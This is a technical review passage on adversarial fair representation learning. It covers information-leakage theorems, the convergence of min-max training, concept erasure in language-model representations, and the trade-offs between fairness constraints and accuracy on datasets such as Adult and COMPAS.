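Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that the problem lies deeper than weak adversaries. Their theorem concerns networks without randomness in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and applies an injective function, one that never gives two different inputs the same output. The S-shaped curves in many networks are injective. For every layer $i$ of such a network, they state that

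$$I(z_i; a) = I(\mathbf{x}; a),$$

so the representation contains exactly as much information about the sensitive feature as the original data. If no two people with different features ever receive the same representation, someone who knows the encoder can work backwards from $z$ to $\mathbf{x}$, and then learn whatever $\mathbf{x}$ reveals about $a$.

For example, suppose $b$ and $a$ are each 0 or 1, and the encoder outputs $z = b + 0.001a$. The four possible values are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001. An adversary with moderate weights will treat 0 and 0.001 as equal, and likewise 1 and 1.001, so it will fail to recover $a$. The encoder has only made $a$ harder to read, because the third decimal place still identifies everyone's group.

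Cerrato and colleagues list the ways out:

- ReLU, a common layer function that replaces every negative number with zero, is not injective, so it can merge people who differ. Nothing ensures that it merges the right ones.
- Computers store numbers with finite precision. In the example, rounding $z$ to two decimal places would delete $a$ completely. Some methods use this deliberately and allow only a few values per number.
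- Random noise can drown a small difference. If the encoder added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to $b + 0.1a$, even someone who knew $b$ could guess $a$ correctly only 52% of the time. Someone who knew $a$ could then guess $b$ correctly only 69% of the time, so the noise also damages the useful feature.

The theorem needs one more condition than the paper states. Its proof treats every layer as one-to-one, but a matrix that turns many numbers into fewer can merge inputs even when the function after it is one-to-one. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two proxies, each equal to $a$ plus its own random variation, independent of $a$. A layer that computes $x_1 - x_2$ cancels $a$ exactly, and no later one-to-one function can recover it. The weights need not be perfect. If each variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the layer computes $x_1 - 0.99x_2$, the best guess of $a$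 is right 50.1% of the time. Deterministic networks can therefore remove sensitive information if the data contain something that cancels it and training finds the right weights. The theorem still explains why we should not expect removal by default.

Cerrato and colleagues trained eight methods on six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, at eleven strengths of the fairness term and on 15 random splits. They report about 225,000 model fits, most of them for tuning. The procedure they describe yields roughly 7,900 finished representations. They attacked each one with AutoML, software that tries many types of classifier and many settings and keeps the best. This took about 110,000 more fits.

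At strong settings of the fairness term, the attacks on four methods did about as well as guessing. All four methods add randomness or restrict the representation to a few values. One is a version of another with its randomness switched off, but it still restricts the values. The attacks on the other four methods, all deterministic in the versions tested, did much better than guessing at many or all settings. One of these methods, a classifier trained with gradient reversal, made fair decisions on COMPAS at strong settings, but its representation still revealed race.

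These results fit the theorem, but they don't isolate the cause, because the successful methods also had different training objectives and only one of the eight used an adversary. A cleaner comparison would add noise or rounding to the gradient-reversal classifier and change nothing else. Cerrato and colleagues did test that classifier with ReLU, to which the theorem doesn't apply, and the attacks still recovered the sensitive feature with little change across the settings. Evidently, training can fail to remove the feature even when the theorem doesn't rule out removing it.

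They also suggest how decisions can look fair even when the representation leaks the group. When the outcome is correlated with the group, a last layer that predicts the outcome poorly will also separate the groups poorly. A buyer who trained a better classifier on the same representation could make the decisions differ between groups again.

### The same result in 2026

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern with data on gene activity in mice. They predicted the animals' age from a representation meant to hide sex, tissue, laboratory equipment and the study each sample came from. To strengthen the adversary, they updated it five times for every two updates of the encoder. The training appeared to work by the usual signs, since the adversary's loss rose and settled and its predictions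 stopped correlating with the true values.

A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered all four properties better than it did with shuffled labels. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial term grew stronger, but not steadily. Paul and colleagues name limited capacity in the adversary as one possible reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because the logistic regression is much simpler than their multilayer adversary. Their other reason, that some of the properties are related to age itself, is harder to dismiss, and a stronger adversary would not remove that conflict. Because the test used such a simple model, it probably understates what a determined attacker could recover.

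### Compared with the selector game

Both approaches change what the predictor receives, and neither has been shown to remove the sensitive information reliably. Auditing one is very different from auditing the other.

| | Selector on the input features | Adversary on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| What training alters | Which features the predictor receives | Every number the predictor receives |
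| Do features keep their meaning? | Yes, a visible feature keeps its original value | No, each number can mix many features |
| Does training need a classifier for the sensitive feature? | No | Yes |
| What can an auditor test? | The list of visible features, and attacks on those features and on the predictions | Attacks on the representation and on the predictions |

The encoder can do more than a selector because it can cancel the group's influence on a proxy, as in $u - r$, while a selector can only show or hide the proxy. But an encoder that does this has the same drawbacks as Zhang and colleagues' debiased predictor. It needs everyone's sensitive feature whenever it is in use, and it treats people with the same $u$ differently.

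Readable features make a selector's mistakes visible. If a fixed selector leaves occupation in place, anyone can see that and dispute it. If a representation carries the same information, nobody can see which features it came from. The mouse study combines both designs. Its first layer is a random mask with one learned probability per gene, and after training a cut-off turns these probabilities into a fixed list. Paul and colleagues could look up the selected genes and found many with known roles in ageing. But the later layers mix those genes together, and the researchers could not tell from the list that the representation still revealed the tissue.

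As Jang and colleagues point out, their game can be trained without a classifier for the sensitive feature, which spares the designer an unstable opponent. With or without that classifier, training still requires each person's group label, and checking the result requires an attacker.

A successful attack proves that sensitive information remains, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is gone, because a different attacker might find it. When the selector is fixed and only a few categories are visible, an auditor can sometimes work out the best possible attack by counting. For the 200 employees, if occupation is the only visible feature, the best possible guess on these data is right for the same 140 people as before. Counting doesn't work if a representation gives each person a different list of decimals, because there are no groups to count. The auditor then has to train several kinds of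 attacker on people the encoder has never seen and judge them by balanced accuracy, which gives only a lower limit on what the representation reveals.

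## Convergence and stability of the training

A new attacker can recover the sensitive feature even when the adversary used in training appears unable to, partly because of how the players learn. Each player takes small steps to improve its own objective while the other player's steps keep changing that objective. These steps may not converge to an equilibrium even when one exists.

### An equilibrium that gradient steps miss

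The simplest example is the game

$$\min_x \max_y\; xy.$$

Its equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because $xy$ is then zero whatever either player does alone. The game in the introduction had squared terms that pulled both players inwards, and this one has none. Simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ give

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta x.$$

From $x = y = 1$ with a step size of 0.1, the players move to 0.9 and 1.1, then to 0.79 and 1.19. The squared distance from the equilibrium changes by a fixed factor:

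$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}$, about 1.64. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and end each circuit further out. Smaller steps, which Zhang and colleagues used, slow the spiral but cannot make it turn inwards in this game, because $1 + \eta^2$ is above 1 for every step size.

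A game over a representation can look just like this near its equilibrium. Suppose the encoder represents every man by the number $x$ and every woman by $-x$, and the adversary gives "man" the probability $\sigma(yz)$ when it reads the number $z$. Everyone's true group then gets the probability $\sigma(xy)$, and for small values the adversary's score is

$$\ln \sigma(xy) \approx -0.693 + \tfrac{1}{2}xy.$$

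The encoder lowers this score and the adversary raises it, so this is the $xy$ game again. Because $x$ oscillates around zero, the encoder keeps swapping signs without hiding anyone's group, as the earlier encoder did.

### Extrapolating the other player's move

In practice, many programs alternate, so that $y$ responds to the new value of $x$. Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets with Prediction Methods*, add one line to this scheme. After $x$ moves, the algorithm assumes that it will make the same move again, and $y$ responds to that predicted position:

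$$x' = x - \eta\, \nabla_x V(x, y), \qquad \bar{x} = x' + (x' - x), \qquad y' = y + \eta\, \nabla_y V(\bar{x}, y).$$

In the $xy$ game this small change is enough to reverse the spiral:

| Updates, step size 0.1 | First step from (1, 1) | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.9 and 1.10 | 1.64 times the start |
| Alternating | 0.9 and 1.09 | Between 0.95 and 1 times the start |
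| Alternating with prediction | 0.9 and 1.08 | About 0.6 times the start |

Yadav and colleagues show that, with small steps, alternating updates behave like a frictionless pendulum, which swings forever. Prediction adds friction, so the distance from the equilibrium decays exponentially.

They also prove a more general guarantee. It requires $V$ to be convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, gradients and distances to stay bounded, and step sizes to shrink as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the step number. If $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the players' average positions over $l$ steps and $(x^*, y^*)$ is the equilibrium, the expected value of

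$$V(\hat{x}, y^*) - V(x^*, \hat{y})$$

falls at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt{l}$. The paper treats this gap as positive everywhere except at an equilibrium. In the $xy$ game, however, it is $\hat{x} \cdot 0 - 0 \cdot \hat{y} = 0$ at every point, so the theorem says nothing about the game that best illustrates the problem. A guarantee about averages is also weak evidence that the players settle, because the points of an endless orbit around zero average to about zero as well. And objectives built from neural networks are rarely convex and concave in the required way, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

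The clearest of these is from image generation. In 25 runs, with five learning rates and five random starts, ordinary training of a standard image generator collapsed 20 times and training with prediction collapsed once. Prediction increased the time per pass through the data only from 35 to 38 seconds. In a task with handwritten digits, where the adversary had to detect whether an image had been corrupted, prediction made little difference at a low learning rate but prevented a collapse at a rate ten times higher.

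The fairness experiment used the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive feature and the networks and scoring rule of Edwards and Storkey. On each of five splits of the data, Yadav and colleagues trained 100 randomly chosen designs and selected the one with the best validation score. According to their plots, prediction improved test scores and led to stronger encoders being selected, which fits the idea that prediction makes larger networks trainable. The experiment did not include a new attacker, so it doesn't show that the encoders hid more information about sex.

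### Making the adversary uncertain instead of wrong

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, change what the encoder aims for. In the standard game, the encoder does best when the adversary gives the true group a probability near zero. With two groups, an adversary that is confidently wrong about everyone reveals as much as one that is right, because an attacker only has to reverse its answers. Roy and Boddeti train the adversary as before but penalise the encoder whenever the adversary's output $h$ differs from even odds. For two groups the penalty is

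$$\ln 2 + h \ln h + (1 - h)\ln(1 - h).$$

| Probability the adversary gives the true group | Encoder's reward in the standard game | Encoder's penalty with maximum entropy | Can an attacker use this output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.37 | Yes, by reversing it |

This also removes the spiral from the earlier example. Near even odds the penalty is about $(xy)^2/8$, and the encoder's step becomes $x \leftarrow x - \eta\, x y^2/4$. The step is proportional to $x$, so if the step is small, $x$ shrinks towards zero without changing sign, and the adversary's weight settles at a fixed value. Roy and Boddeti plotted a similar contrast for a game in which the encoder, predictor and adversary each had a single weight. With the predictor's weight held at zero, the standard version circled and their version converged. Their example is easy,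 though, because every person has the same input, so the adversary has nothing to learn and even odds are the best output for both players.

The advantage exists only while the adversary is behind. If it caught up fully after every change to the encoder, $h$ would equal the true probability of the group given $z$, and both objectives would become the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln h_{\text{true}}] = \mathbb{E}[h \ln h + (1 - h)\ln(1 - h)] = -H(a \mid z).$$

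Here $h_{\text{true}}$ is the probability given to a person's true group. Maximum entropy therefore changes the encoder's path during training but not the solution of an ideal game. This identity rules out Roy and Boddeti's suggestion that the standard objective is worse even against an optimal adversary. Maximum entropy still has a practical benefit, because the encoder's penalty doesn't use group labels and the encoder can therefore also learn from records that lack them.

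The best result comes from photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with the lighting direction as the sensitive feature. The predictor identified the person 89% of the time in both the standard and maximum-entropy versions of the game. New attackers guessed the lighting direction correctly 57% of the time after the standard version and 40% after the maximum-entropy version, compared with 20% by chance.

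The tabular results are much less convincing. On Adult, attackers guessed sex with 67.7% accuracy after standard training and 65.5% after maximum entropy training. But *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) puts random guessing at 67.4%, so the lower figure only means that the attacker did worse than chance. The German Credit figures conflict. Roy and Boddeti report that their method predicted credit with 86.3% accuracy, but the later paper, which shares an author, lists it at 72.5%.

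### Solving the game without playing it

Sadeghi and colleagues avoid the training problem by making the players simple enough to solve for directly. The encoder multiplies the features by a matrix. The predictor and adversary are linear regressions, which the method judges by their squared error. For any given encoder, a formula gives the smallest error that each regression can reach, $J_y$ for the outcome and $J_a$ for the sensitive feature. The encoder then has to minimise

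$$(1 - \lambda)\,J_y - \lambda\,J_a, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

This function is neither convex nor smooth, but its exact minimum comes from a standard matrix calculation. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, let $\mathbf{c}_a$ and $\mathbf{c}_y$ list their covariances with the sensitive feature and the outcome. The encoder keeps the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues of

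$$\mathbf{B} = \lambda\, \mathbf{c}_a \mathbf{c}_a^\top - (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbf{c}_y \mathbf{c}_y^\top.$$

An eigenvector is a weighted combination of the features here, and a negative eigenvalue means that the combination helps the predictor more than it helps the adversary, given $\lambda$. Suppose the first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with $a$ and 0.3 with $y$, and the second has correlations of 0 and 0.2. The best encoder keeps one number per person:

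| $\lambda$ | Weights on the two features | Correlation with $y$ | Correlation with $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 and 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Close to 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

There is no starting point or step size to choose, and every run on the same data gives the same answer. A kernel version first applies a fixed nonlinear transformation to the features, then solves the same kind of problem. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of people, unless it works from a sample of them.

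Comparison with the exact solution also shows how much the training itself worsens the trade-off. Sadeghi and colleagues trained the same game on artificial data by simultaneous gradient steps, and over most of the range of $\lambda$ the trained players reached worse trade-offs than the exact solution. On most other datasets they found gradient training "highly unstable", despite trying various settings and optimisers.

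On Adult, the linear encoder reduced 14 features to one number. A classifier trained on that number predicted income with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 85.0% from the raw data, and a new attacker did no better than random guessing. On the face photographs, the attacker's accuracy fell to 20% or 21%, essentially chance, while accuracy at identifying the person was 81% with the linear encoder and 86% with the kernel version. These attackers were small neural networks, so the tests were stricter than the theory, which covers only linear regression.

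### What linear erasure leaves behind

A linear attacker gives each person a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in their representation. If two groups have the same average representation, they also have the same average score, whatever the weights. Under the usual convex losses, varying the scores around that average cannot lower the attacker's average loss, so the attacker can do no better than give everyone the same score. Equal averages are therefore enough to defeat every linear attacker trained with such a loss.

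Equal average predictions are not enough to defeat every attacker. In the earlier example, the predictions were 0.6 in one group and either 0.2 or 1.0 in the other. The averages are equal, but a nonlinear attacker would identify everyone's group.

Concept erasure in language models, which usually means editing the representations of a finished model, has run into the same limit. R-LACE (2022) keeps an adversarial game but restricts the adversary to linear classifiers. LEACE (2023) replaces the game with a least-squares formula for a linear edit that removes everything a linear attacker could use. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that neither method protects against nonlinear attackers. They add that applying linear erasure after a kernel transformation doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can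 look for nonlinear patterns in the transformed space.

As recently as July 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* described removal that also withstands nonlinear attackers as "largely an open problem". Newer methods mostly replace the adversary with a direct measure of dependence. Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which roughly measures whether pairs of people with similar representations belong to the same group more often than they would by chance. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the representation and the group are fully independent. Obliviator trains a series of encoders to reduce HSIC, and between encoders it solves an eigenvalue problem that makes the useful information easier to preserve.

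Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, simplify this to one training run with two terms:

$$\min_{e,\, d}\; \bigl\| \mathbf{x} - d(e(\mathbf{x}), a) \bigr\|^2 + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}(e(\mathbf{x}), a).$$

The decoder $d$ receives the sensitive feature separately, so the encoder $e$ can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. The encoder and decoder share one objective, so their training cannot cycle as it can between two opponents.

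They tested both methods on short biographies. The sensitive feature was gender, and the task was to predict which of 28 professions the person had. The figures compare the methods at about the same accuracy in predicting gender. The range for Obliviator covers versions trained with and without profession labels, and Simai and colleagues' method doesn't use those labels.

| Language model supplying the representations | New attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
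|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

Always answering "man" would be right 53.7% of the time, so the erasure is close to complete for BERT but not for LLaMA. This was a serious test, because the attackers had five hidden layers and Simai and colleagues kept the highest accuracy from three attempts. But they trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. This gives little evidence about stability, because a user who trains once may get a worse result.

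Their theorem states that an encoder with perfect reconstruction and exact independence from the sensitive feature preserves as much information as any deterministic encoder could while hiding that feature. It doesn't show that training reaches either condition. It also assumes that everything else about a person is independent of the sensitive feature, which is false for gender and profession. In a simulation that gradually weakened this independence, attackers stayed near chance, and most of the information the encoder lost was tied to the sensitive feature.

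### Measuring the distance to a known optimum

Researchers seldom know how well the best possible encoder would perform. In *Censored and Fair Universal Representations using Generative Adversarial Models*, Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019) built a case where they could calculate this. Each person has 32 features, normally distributed around $\mu$ for one group and $-\mu$ for the other. The encoder adds random noise, with a limit on how far it can move the data on average. The attacker knows all the distributions and makes the best possible guess of each person's group.

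The best encoder of this kind puts noise where the groups are easiest to tell apart. If feature $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the added noise should be

$$\max\bigl(c\,|\mu_i| - \sigma_i^2,\; 0\bigr),$$

where the noise limit determines the constant $c$. Take two features with variance 1, $\mu = (1, 0.5)$, equal groups and a total noise variance of 2. The formula assigns 1.67 to the first feature and 0.33 to the second. The best attack is then right 77.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% if both features receive equal noise and 86.8% if neither receives any.

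Kairouz and colleagues then trained an encoder on 20,000 samples without giving it these formulas. They trained it against a small neural network, which they updated before each encoder update. The ideal attacker's accuracy against the finished encoder was within about 0.7 percentage points of the theoretical optimum.

Adversarial training can therefore come very close to the solution of a game. But this encoder had only two adjustable numbers per feature, and the solution is optimal only among encoders that add independent noise. An encoder that also took the group as input could subtract each group's average, which in the two-feature example would hide the group completely while moving the data less than the noise does (1.25 instead of 2).

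### Training the selector

The 2019 selector game, FAIAS, is more likely to stop early than to circle. In the $xy$ game, the players can circle because each player's best direction depends on the sign of the other's number. A FAIAS predictor, by contrast, can always reduce the sensitivity loss by ignoring the sensitive feature, and the selector then has nothing left to learn from.

The earlier pure-proxy example shows how the result depends on how fast the players learn. Let $p$ be the probability of showing the proxy, and let $w$ measure how strongly the predictor reacts to the sensitive feature, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the full effect). The sensitivity loss is $w(0.30 - 0.192p)$. The players start at $w = 1$ and $p = 0.5$ and take small gradient steps directly on $w$ and $p$, ignoring accuracy.

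| Predictor's learning rate relative to the selector's | Probability of showing the proxy when $w$ reaches 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | 0% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 45% |

The game converges in every row, with a final sensitivity loss of zero. But with a fast predictor, the selector barely begins to hide the proxy. Yadav and colleagues designed their prediction step to damp a rotation that this game lacks, so it would not obviously help, and a slower predictor would help more.

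Noise in the score-function gradient slows the selector further. The gradient multiplies the same change $R$ by $s_j - p_j$ for every feature $j$, so only an average over many masks can separate the features' effects, and the COMPAS data in the 2019 experiments had 401 features.

Suppose the selector shows sex and a certain proxy each with probability one half, adding sex changes the output by about 0.10, and showing the proxy lowers that change by 0.002. The average update for the proxy is then −0.0005 times the step size, but single updates are around +0.05 or −0.05 times the step size. The average needs about 40,000 draws to reach twice its standard error. With roughly 3,700 people in the training set and one mask per person, that is 11 passes through the data, during which the predictor keeps changing. If a fixed total effect is spread evenly over all the features, the number of draws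 grows with the square of the number of features, so going from the 20 features of German Credit to 401 would multiply the draws needed by about 400.

Adam does not remove this problem. The earlier estimate of 22,000 steps to lower a probability from 0.5 to 0.1 was for steps that all go in the same direction. In a batch of 100 people, the useful part of the proxy's update is only a tenth as large as the noise, so the same change would take at least 220,000 steps.

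A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the recent average of $R$, from $R$ before multiplying by $s_j - p_j$. Because $s_j - p_j$ averages zero, this leaves the average update unchanged. If $R$ typically varies by 0.02 around its average of 0.10, the baseline cuts the noise to a fifth and the number of draws from 40,000 to 1,600. The 2019 update rule does not include a baseline.

The signal also fades as training succeeds. Since $R$ is never negative, the average update for any feature can be no larger than the sensitivity loss times the step size:

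$$p_j(1 - p_j)\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_j = 0]\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R].$$

In the 2019 game, the noise shrinks along with $R$. The 2024 selector's objective also contains cross-entropy, which stays well above zero for any realistic task. If that selector learns by the same kind of gradient, the noise from the cross-entropy remains when the sensitivity loss falls. If a proxy's effect on the sensitivity loss then dropped tenfold, detecting the effect would take about a hundred times as many draws.

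The main texts of the two FAIAS papers neither prove that the two players converge nor show training curves. Plots of the selection probabilities from several random starts would show whether the selector stabilized before the predictor stopped responding to it, and whether the selector hid the same features in every run.

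## What independence costs in accuracy

Even if adversarial training converges, the predictor may be less accurate, because a prediction that is independent of the group cannot fully follow an outcome that differs between groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the resulting errors, but the bound is too low to explain the losses in accuracy that researchers usually report.

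### The base-rate bound

A group's base rate $p_a$ is the share of its members with the positive outcome. Let $q_a$ be the share that the predictor labels positive and $e_a$ the share it labels wrongly. If 40% of a group are high earners and the predictor labels 50% of the group high, at least 10% of the group must have the wrong label. In general,

$$|p_a - q_a| \le e_a.$$

Demographic parity gives both groups the same rate $q$. The distance between the two base rates cannot exceed the distance from one to $q$ plus the distance from $q$ to the other, so

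$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; |p_1 - q| + |q - p_0| \;\le\; e_1 + e_0.$$

The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates. If parity holds only approximately, and the groups' rates of positive predictions differ by $\Delta$, the same steps give $e_0 + e_1 \ge |p_1 - p_0| - \Delta$. For a representation, $\Delta$ is at most the score of the best possible adversary in LAFTR's game for demographic parity, so the minimum total of the two error rates rises as the representation hides the group better.

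In the Adult test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men earn above the threshold. Under demographic parity, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.19, but a predictor can still be very accurate overall. Suppose it labels every man correctly, so that 30.0% of men are labelled "high". To match that share among women, it gives the "high" label to all the high-earning women and to enough low-earning women to reach 30.0%. The error rate is then zero for men and 19.1% for women. Women make up a third of the test set, so the overall accuracy is about 93.6%.

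No method described so far comes close to the bound on Adult. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression was 86.0% accurate, and its two error rates added up to 24.5%. The bound would allow the same total under perfect parity, so it cannot explain why accuracy falls when such a model is made fairer.

Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows the same slack. They trained a network on a cleaned version of Adult, with base rates of 11.3% and 31.0%, against an adversary that read the network's last hidden layer. The last column of the table below applies their bound to each result.

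| Weight on the adversary | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of error rates | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 84.3% | 18.9 points | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 83.8% | 11.3 points | 28.6% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 points | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 points | 36.0% | 16.9% |

Closing most of the gap lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The last step lowered it by another 3.5 points and barely narrowed the gap, which suggests poor training more than a loss that parity requires. At that setting the network misclassified roughly 12.4% of women, while labelling every woman a low earner would have misclassified 11.3%.

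Independence also did little to equalise the error rates. The network's error rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for men than for women without the adversary, and 10.6 points higher with the adversary at a weight of 5. Zhao and Gordon prove that independence limits this difference when the outcome is almost fully predictable and the best decision rule is similar in both groups, but income in the Adult dataset is far from fully predictable.

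### What parity costs an imperfect predictor

The loss in accuracy depends on how many people have a predicted probability near 50%. If the predictor correctly gives someone a probability $p$ of a high income, reversing that person's predicted label lowers the expected number of correct predictions by $|2p - 1|$. This is 0.10 for someone with a 45% chance and 0.90 for someone with a 5% chance. Reversing the labels of people near the cut-off therefore achieves parity with the smallest loss. A perfect predictor gives everyone a probability of 0 or 1, so every reversed label adds a full error. The bound can be exact only in this case.

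In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, debiasing closed a gap of about 42 points between the groups' selection rates and lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. A calculation from the distributions shows that no other pair of cut-offs on the same information would reach parity with a smaller loss of accuracy. At the new cut-offs, the weakest candidate selected in the group that gained from debiasing has a 34% chance of the positive outcome, and the strongest candidate rejected in the other group has a 66% chance, so selecting slightly more people in both groups would lose as much accuracy in one as it gained in the other.

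### Why equalized odds escapes the bound

Equalized odds escapes the bound because it lets the groups' positive rates differ, by $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_1 - p_0)$, as the introduction derived. For a predictor that is better than chance, putting this difference into the approximate bound gives

$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |p_1 - p_0|\,\bigl(1 - (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\bigr).$$

The right side shrinks as the predictor improves, and reaches zero when it is perfect.

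*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) extends this to representations. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, every classifier trained on it satisfies equalized odds for that outcome. The gap between the groups' positive prediction rates is also no larger than the difference in their base rates. *Kernel-based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) proves that the conflict with demographic parity persists when equalized odds holds only approximately. If base rates differ, the representation still supports useful predictions, and the violation of equalized odds is small enough, some later predictor must violate demographic parity.

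Equalized odds reduces accuracy in a different way. When the features predict the outcome better for one group than for another, a method that cannot improve predictions for the second group has to make them worse for the first. Zhang and colleagues' debiased model equalized its miss rates largely by missing more high-earning men.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to equalise overall error rates with a method called CFair, which trains one adversary for each outcome and gives errors on both outcomes the same total weight. On Adult, at the strongest setting, CFair almost eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women, which stayed near 12 points for the other methods. But it lost considerable accuracy, because only a quarter of the people in the data are high earners and the equal weighting made errors on them count for more. On COMPAS, where the outcomes are nearly balanced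 (about 47% of people reoffend), CFair lost the least accuracy of the methods tested.

### Effective or harmless

Jones and Glocker (2025) make a broader argument in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, summarising work by Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call a fair representation effective if it contains no information about the group, whereas ordinary training would have kept some, and harmless if it is as informative about the outcome as the full input on the test data. They prove that a representation cannot be both when the training and test data follow the same distribution.

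Their proof uses causal diagrams, but the core of the argument works without them:

1. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the correct probability of the outcome for each input. Assume that it keeps only the information this forecast needs.
2. If a fair representation is harmless, anyone can compute the same forecast from it.
3. If the representation is independent of the group, so is everything computed from it, including that forecast.
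4. Ordinary training would then have kept nothing about the group, so there was nothing to remove, and the fair representation is not effective.

If the input includes the sensitive feature, the correct forecasts within each group average to that group's base rate. When the base rates differ, these forecasts cannot be independent of the group, so a representation that is independent of the group must lose some information about the outcome.

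A predictor can lose information without losing accuracy. If adding a person's sex changes a forecast from 90% to 80%, the predicted label stays the same. With limited data, a network may predict better after losing a feature, because it has fewer accidental patterns to learn. The theorem allows both cases. But it does imply that if accuracy rises on ordinary test data, the reason can't be that the removed information was misleading, because that information was as useful there as in the training data.

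### When the test data differ

Removing sensitive information can improve a predictor's accuracy if the training data contain a bias that is absent where the predictor will be used. Suppose a hospital's records omit many cases of a disease in one group. A network that can recognise the group learns to underdiagnose the disease in it. Removing information about the group may then improve the network's diagnoses, though its measured accuracy would fall if it were tested against the same faulty records.

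Jones and Glocker tested this on medical images. They first measured how well a classifier could recognise a patient's group, using the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. For sex, that chance was 64% from photographs of the back of the eye and 99% from chest X-rays. To imitate missed diagnoses, they then changed a quarter of one group's positive training labels to negative and tested on correct labels. The networks became significantly less accurate only where the chance was 90% or more. Where the group was harder to recognise, the networks had to learn one rule for everybody, and the other group's correct labels largely made up for the wrong ones.

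Fair representations followed the same pattern. In tests on three kinds of bias, with three random starts each, they helped the disadvantaged group and left the other group's accuracy about the same when the groups were easy to tell apart, but substantially reduced accuracy for both when the groups were hard to tell apart. The results also varied greatly with the kind of bias, and no one can tell from the data alone which kind is present. Jones and Glocker therefore argue that someone who knows the field must decide which links between group and outcome are unfair before choosing a method or a measure.

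### Results from shared tests

Accuracy figures from separate papers are hard to compare. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found in *FFB* that reported accuracies on Adult differed by as much as 17 percentage points. Their Fair Fairness Benchmark compares methods under one set of rules, across 14 datasets and 45,079 experiments. They first trained ordinary networks ten times on each dataset, changing the data split and the random start each time. The table shows the average and standard deviation for the datasets that also appear in the FAIAS experiments.

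| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 85.4 ± 0.3% | 16.7 ± 0.7 points |
| COMPAS (sex) | 67.1 ± 0.8% | 13.4 ± 2.5 points |
| COMPAS (race) | 67.1 ± 1.1% | 16.8 ± 3.5 points |
| CelebA, attractiveness (sex) | 78.2 ± 0.4% | 52.4 ± 1.3 points |
| German Credit (sex) | 75.4 ± 2.0% | 7.4 ± 4.4 points |
| Bank Marketing (age) | 91.2 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 4.3 points |

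On German Credit, a method could appear to halve the gap because of a lucky split of the data. Han and colleagues do not recommend German Credit or Bank Marketing for testing fairness, and these were two of the three datasets in the 2019 FAIAS experiments.

They then compared fairness methods in 27,568 runs. A penalty based on HSIC, the dependence measure from the previous section, had the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, although it did less well on images. Adversarial debiasing performed poorly, with scattered results that showed no clear trade-off. Raising the adversary's weight did not reliably make the predictions fairer, whereas raising the corresponding weight did for most of the other methods. LAFTR, which applies its adversary to the representation, had the most stable fairness during training. The benchmark reports these rankings as plots, so the size of the differences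 is hard to state.

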